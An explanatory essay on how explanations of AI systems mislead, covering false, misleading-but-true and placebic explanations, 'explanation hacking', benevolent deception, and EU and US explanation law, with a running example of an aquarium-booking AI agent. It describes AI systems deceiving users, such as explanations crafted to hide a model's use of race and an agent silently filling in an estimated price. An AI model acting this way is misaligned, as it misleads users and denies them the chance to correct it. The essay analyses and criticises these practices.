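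The aquarium booking shows what such tests can miss. Suppose the explanation is "The agent multiplied the number of people by the ticket prices on the website." It leaves out at least three things:

| Left out | Would changing it alter the agent's total? | Would changing it alter what the school finally pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which the agent opened the pages | No | No |
| Ticket type the agent selected | Yes, from 750 to 1,050 dollars | No, because the surcharge makes up the difference |
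| Where the pupils live | No, because the agent never had this information | Yes, by up to 300 dollars |

Leaving out the page order is a harmless idealization by any standard, so Rudin's conclusion is too strong. But a test that compares the explanation only with the agent's behaviour would also let a designer leave out where the pupils live. Sullivan distinguishes how an explanation simplifies a model from how the model simplifies the world. The teacher lost money because of how the agent simplified the world, so a designer has to check an omission against the final bill as well as the log.

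The comparison with physics is weakest in terms of audience. People who use the ideal gas law generally know where it stops working, but most users of an AI system don't know where its explanation stops working. Sullivan therefore wants explanations to be labeled as idealizations for users.

### False statements

An explanation of the booking could mislead the teacher in three ways:

- It could make a *false statement*, such as "The agent checked where your pupils live."
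- It could make a *true statement that invites a false inference*, such as "The agent used the prices on the aquarium's website."
- It could make an *empty statement*, such as "The agent chose this ticket because its analysis selected it."

An explanation of a black-box model can predict the model's output well and still be false about the cause, so comparing it with the log may not reveal the error. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts new arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model that imitates the first but uses race could match many of its predictions. An explanation based on the second model would then attribute a black defendant's high risk rating to his race, although the original model never uses race.

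Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS is secret, so she can only argue that it may not depend on race. Even if race isn't an input, the scores could be unfair, because age and criminal history can carry much of the same information.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019) produced the opposite error on purpose. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to decide who gets bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted, and wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated it. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one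 of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to put it into use.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would trust the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with the wanted facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

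Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 10 and 70 percent is large. Accuracy can't explain the gap, because students put the least trust in the most accurate of the three imitations.

Rudin's argument concerns the few percent of cases where an imitation disagrees with the model, but these students would have been misled even if the two had always agreed. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features, *x₁* and *x₂*, that always have the same value in the data. The model outputs yes if *x₂* ≥ 0, but the explanation gives the rule as *x₁* ≥ 0. Because the features always match, the explanation gets a perfect score for agreement with the model. If *x₂* is a forbidden feature and *x₁* a harmless one, the explanation hides the model's use of the forbidden feature, which is what the reader wanted to know about.

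Whether these explanations were false depends on how one reads them. They were about 98 percent accurate as summaries of the model's predictions, and the researchers had warned everyone that they showed correlations, not causes. The students apparently still read them as lists of what the model used. Rudin suggests the term "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations", but the warning's apparent failure gives some reason to doubt that a new label would be enough.

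Letting people ask questions may work better. Six more students could explore different explanations of the same model. They could ask, for example, how it treated defendants of different races, even though the first explanation had left race out. Only one of the six trusted the model, though this is a very small group.

### True statements that suggest something false

An accurate explanation can also mislead. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. An attribution method correctly shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction. The patient may conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough to reduce the risk, but that doesn't follow from the attribution.

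Another kind of explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the prediction, such as lower blood pressure combined with more exercise. The patient may wrongly conclude from this that blood pressure and exercise contributed most to the prediction. Xuan and colleagues propose showing both kinds of explanation, which they call *complementary explanations*, so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other.

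A disclaimer listing all of an explanation's limits would overwhelm the reader, and a shorter one may omit the limit that matters. Xuan and colleagues therefore start from the mistakes that people make in user studies and look for a second explanation that corrects them. It should add something not already in the main explanation, possibly at a different level of detail, but the two need enough in common for the reader to connect them.

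They express part of this as a formula. If *H*(*Y*) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount it shares with the main explanation *X*, then

information gain = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*).

The formula doesn't measure whether the new information corrects a mistake. Suppose the main explanation gives the total of 750 dollars and the resident child price. One addition gives the non-resident price and total, and another gives the adult price and the aquarium's opening hours. If each contains three facts, one of which is already in the main explanation, both have a gain of 3 − 1 = 2. Only the addition about non-residents would save the teacher 300 dollars. The formula therefore can't find the likely misreading, which is most of the work. Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested whether their pairs reduce misunderstanding or work better than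 a disclaimer.

Rudin criticizes researchers for showing a saliency map only for the correct label. In one example, a model labels a photograph "husky", and the map for that label looks convincing because the highlighted area contains the dog. But the map for "transverse flute" on the same photograph looks almost the same. Showing both maps could help users see that the highlighting doesn't explain why the model chose one label over the other.

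### Statements with no content

In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a plain request and 94 percent agreed when she said she was in a rush. When she instead said "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information, 93 percent agreed.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw *placebic* explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," which have the form of a reason but add no information.

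| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreed that they trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

People who had learned nothing about the algorithm were at least as likely to feel they understood it as people who had read a real explanation. However, the groups were too small for statistical tests, and all the participants had a background in IT. The placebic text also included a promise that the recommended meal would give "the best result", and those who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to this promise rather than to the empty reason.

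Bad explanations don't always increase trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. People may notice when an explanation looks odd but not when it reads smoothly and contains nothing, which would explain why some bad explanations increase trust and others don't. If so, language models make the problem worse, because they rarely write sentences that look odd.

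Eiband and colleagues recommend that experiments compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content or simply to being given an explanation. Many experiments on explanations lack this comparison.

To check for empty statements, a designer can ask whether the software would have produced the same sentence if the agent had done something else. For example, "The agent chose this ticket because its analysis selected it" is empty because it would fit either child ticket, while "The agent chose the resident ticket" fits only one of them.

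### When the provider benefits

The company that sells an agent usually also writes its explanations, and it gains if users trust them. Lakkaraju and Bastani's software searched for short, accurate rules that mentioned the facts users wanted and left out the ones they objected to. A company that tries several explanations and keeps the one users rate highest is doing much the same search by hand, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Sullivan calls the general problem *explanation hacking*. Some methods are so flexible that a provider can choose to show only the explanations users find agreeable.

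Some designers defend a degree of deception. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defines benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer, and argues that designers should study it instead of pretending it doesn't exist. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes some examples Adar has collected. Researchers have experimented with rehabilitation robots that understate how hard patients are pushing, so that the patients try harder and recover faster. When Netflix's personalized recommendations fail, the service shows popular films instead without telling users.

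These cases are persuasive partly because the user loses little. A patient wants to recover, and knowing the true force wouldn't help her. A viewer who gets a generic list of films can ignore it.

A telephone network of the 1960s hid its errors in a way that is hard to defend. When its switches misdialled, engineers let the call go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed that they had made the mistake and tried again, so the company kept its reputation for reliability. An AI agent that can't find a price and fills in an estimate without saying so also hides a failure, but its user may never find out that anything went wrong.

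Under this definition, the designer also decides what benefits the user. Pacific Standard compares designers with doctors who soften a diagnosis. Both know far more than the people they serve, who may resent the deception if they discover it. A person who hires a trainer has at least agreed to be pushed and can ask to see the treadmill's display, but the teacher made no such agreement with the company behind her agent.

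Benevolent deception is a particularly bad idea in explanations, because people use them to decide whether to step in. A lift's doors still close if its "close door" button does nothing, but if the agent hides a guess in its explanation so that the teacher won't worry, she loses her chance to correct it. A simplification is easier to defend if learning what it left out wouldn't change the user's decision.

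### What the law requires

Some laws require explanations of automated decisions, and courts and regulators have had to decide what counts as an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's press release on its judgment in case C-203/22.

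The Court was interpreting the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the Court's reading of this phrase, which requires the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A plausible account of how such assessments usually work would not meet this requirement.

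To meet the standard, an explanation must be both intelligible and concise. Most people can't understand a complex formula, and a detailed description of every step is too long. A firm may do better by telling the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. By this standard, the totals for residents and non-residents might explain the price to the teacher, but the full aquarium log would not.

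The ruling also limits what firms can withhold. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if a firm considers part of the information a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that turns down an applicant and gives reasons must state the specific, principal ones. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score, which would be a placebic explanation. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, even if they sound strange. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to say so rather than give a more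 believable reason.

Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how a factor counted against an applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, although the applicant has to guess whether she had lived at her address for too short a time. The regulation is therefore stricter about false and empty statements than about true ones that people may misread.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit. Article 13 will require providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for a credit system are meant for the bank rather than the loan applicant, and have to cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks.

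Article 86 applies when an organization uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects a person. If she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't list these elements, so organizations will have some freedom to choose them until courts or regulators say more.

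None of these rules was written for a case like the aquarium booking, where the agent was buying tickets for the teacher, not making a decision about her. The company behind the agent therefore decides whether she sees one total or two.
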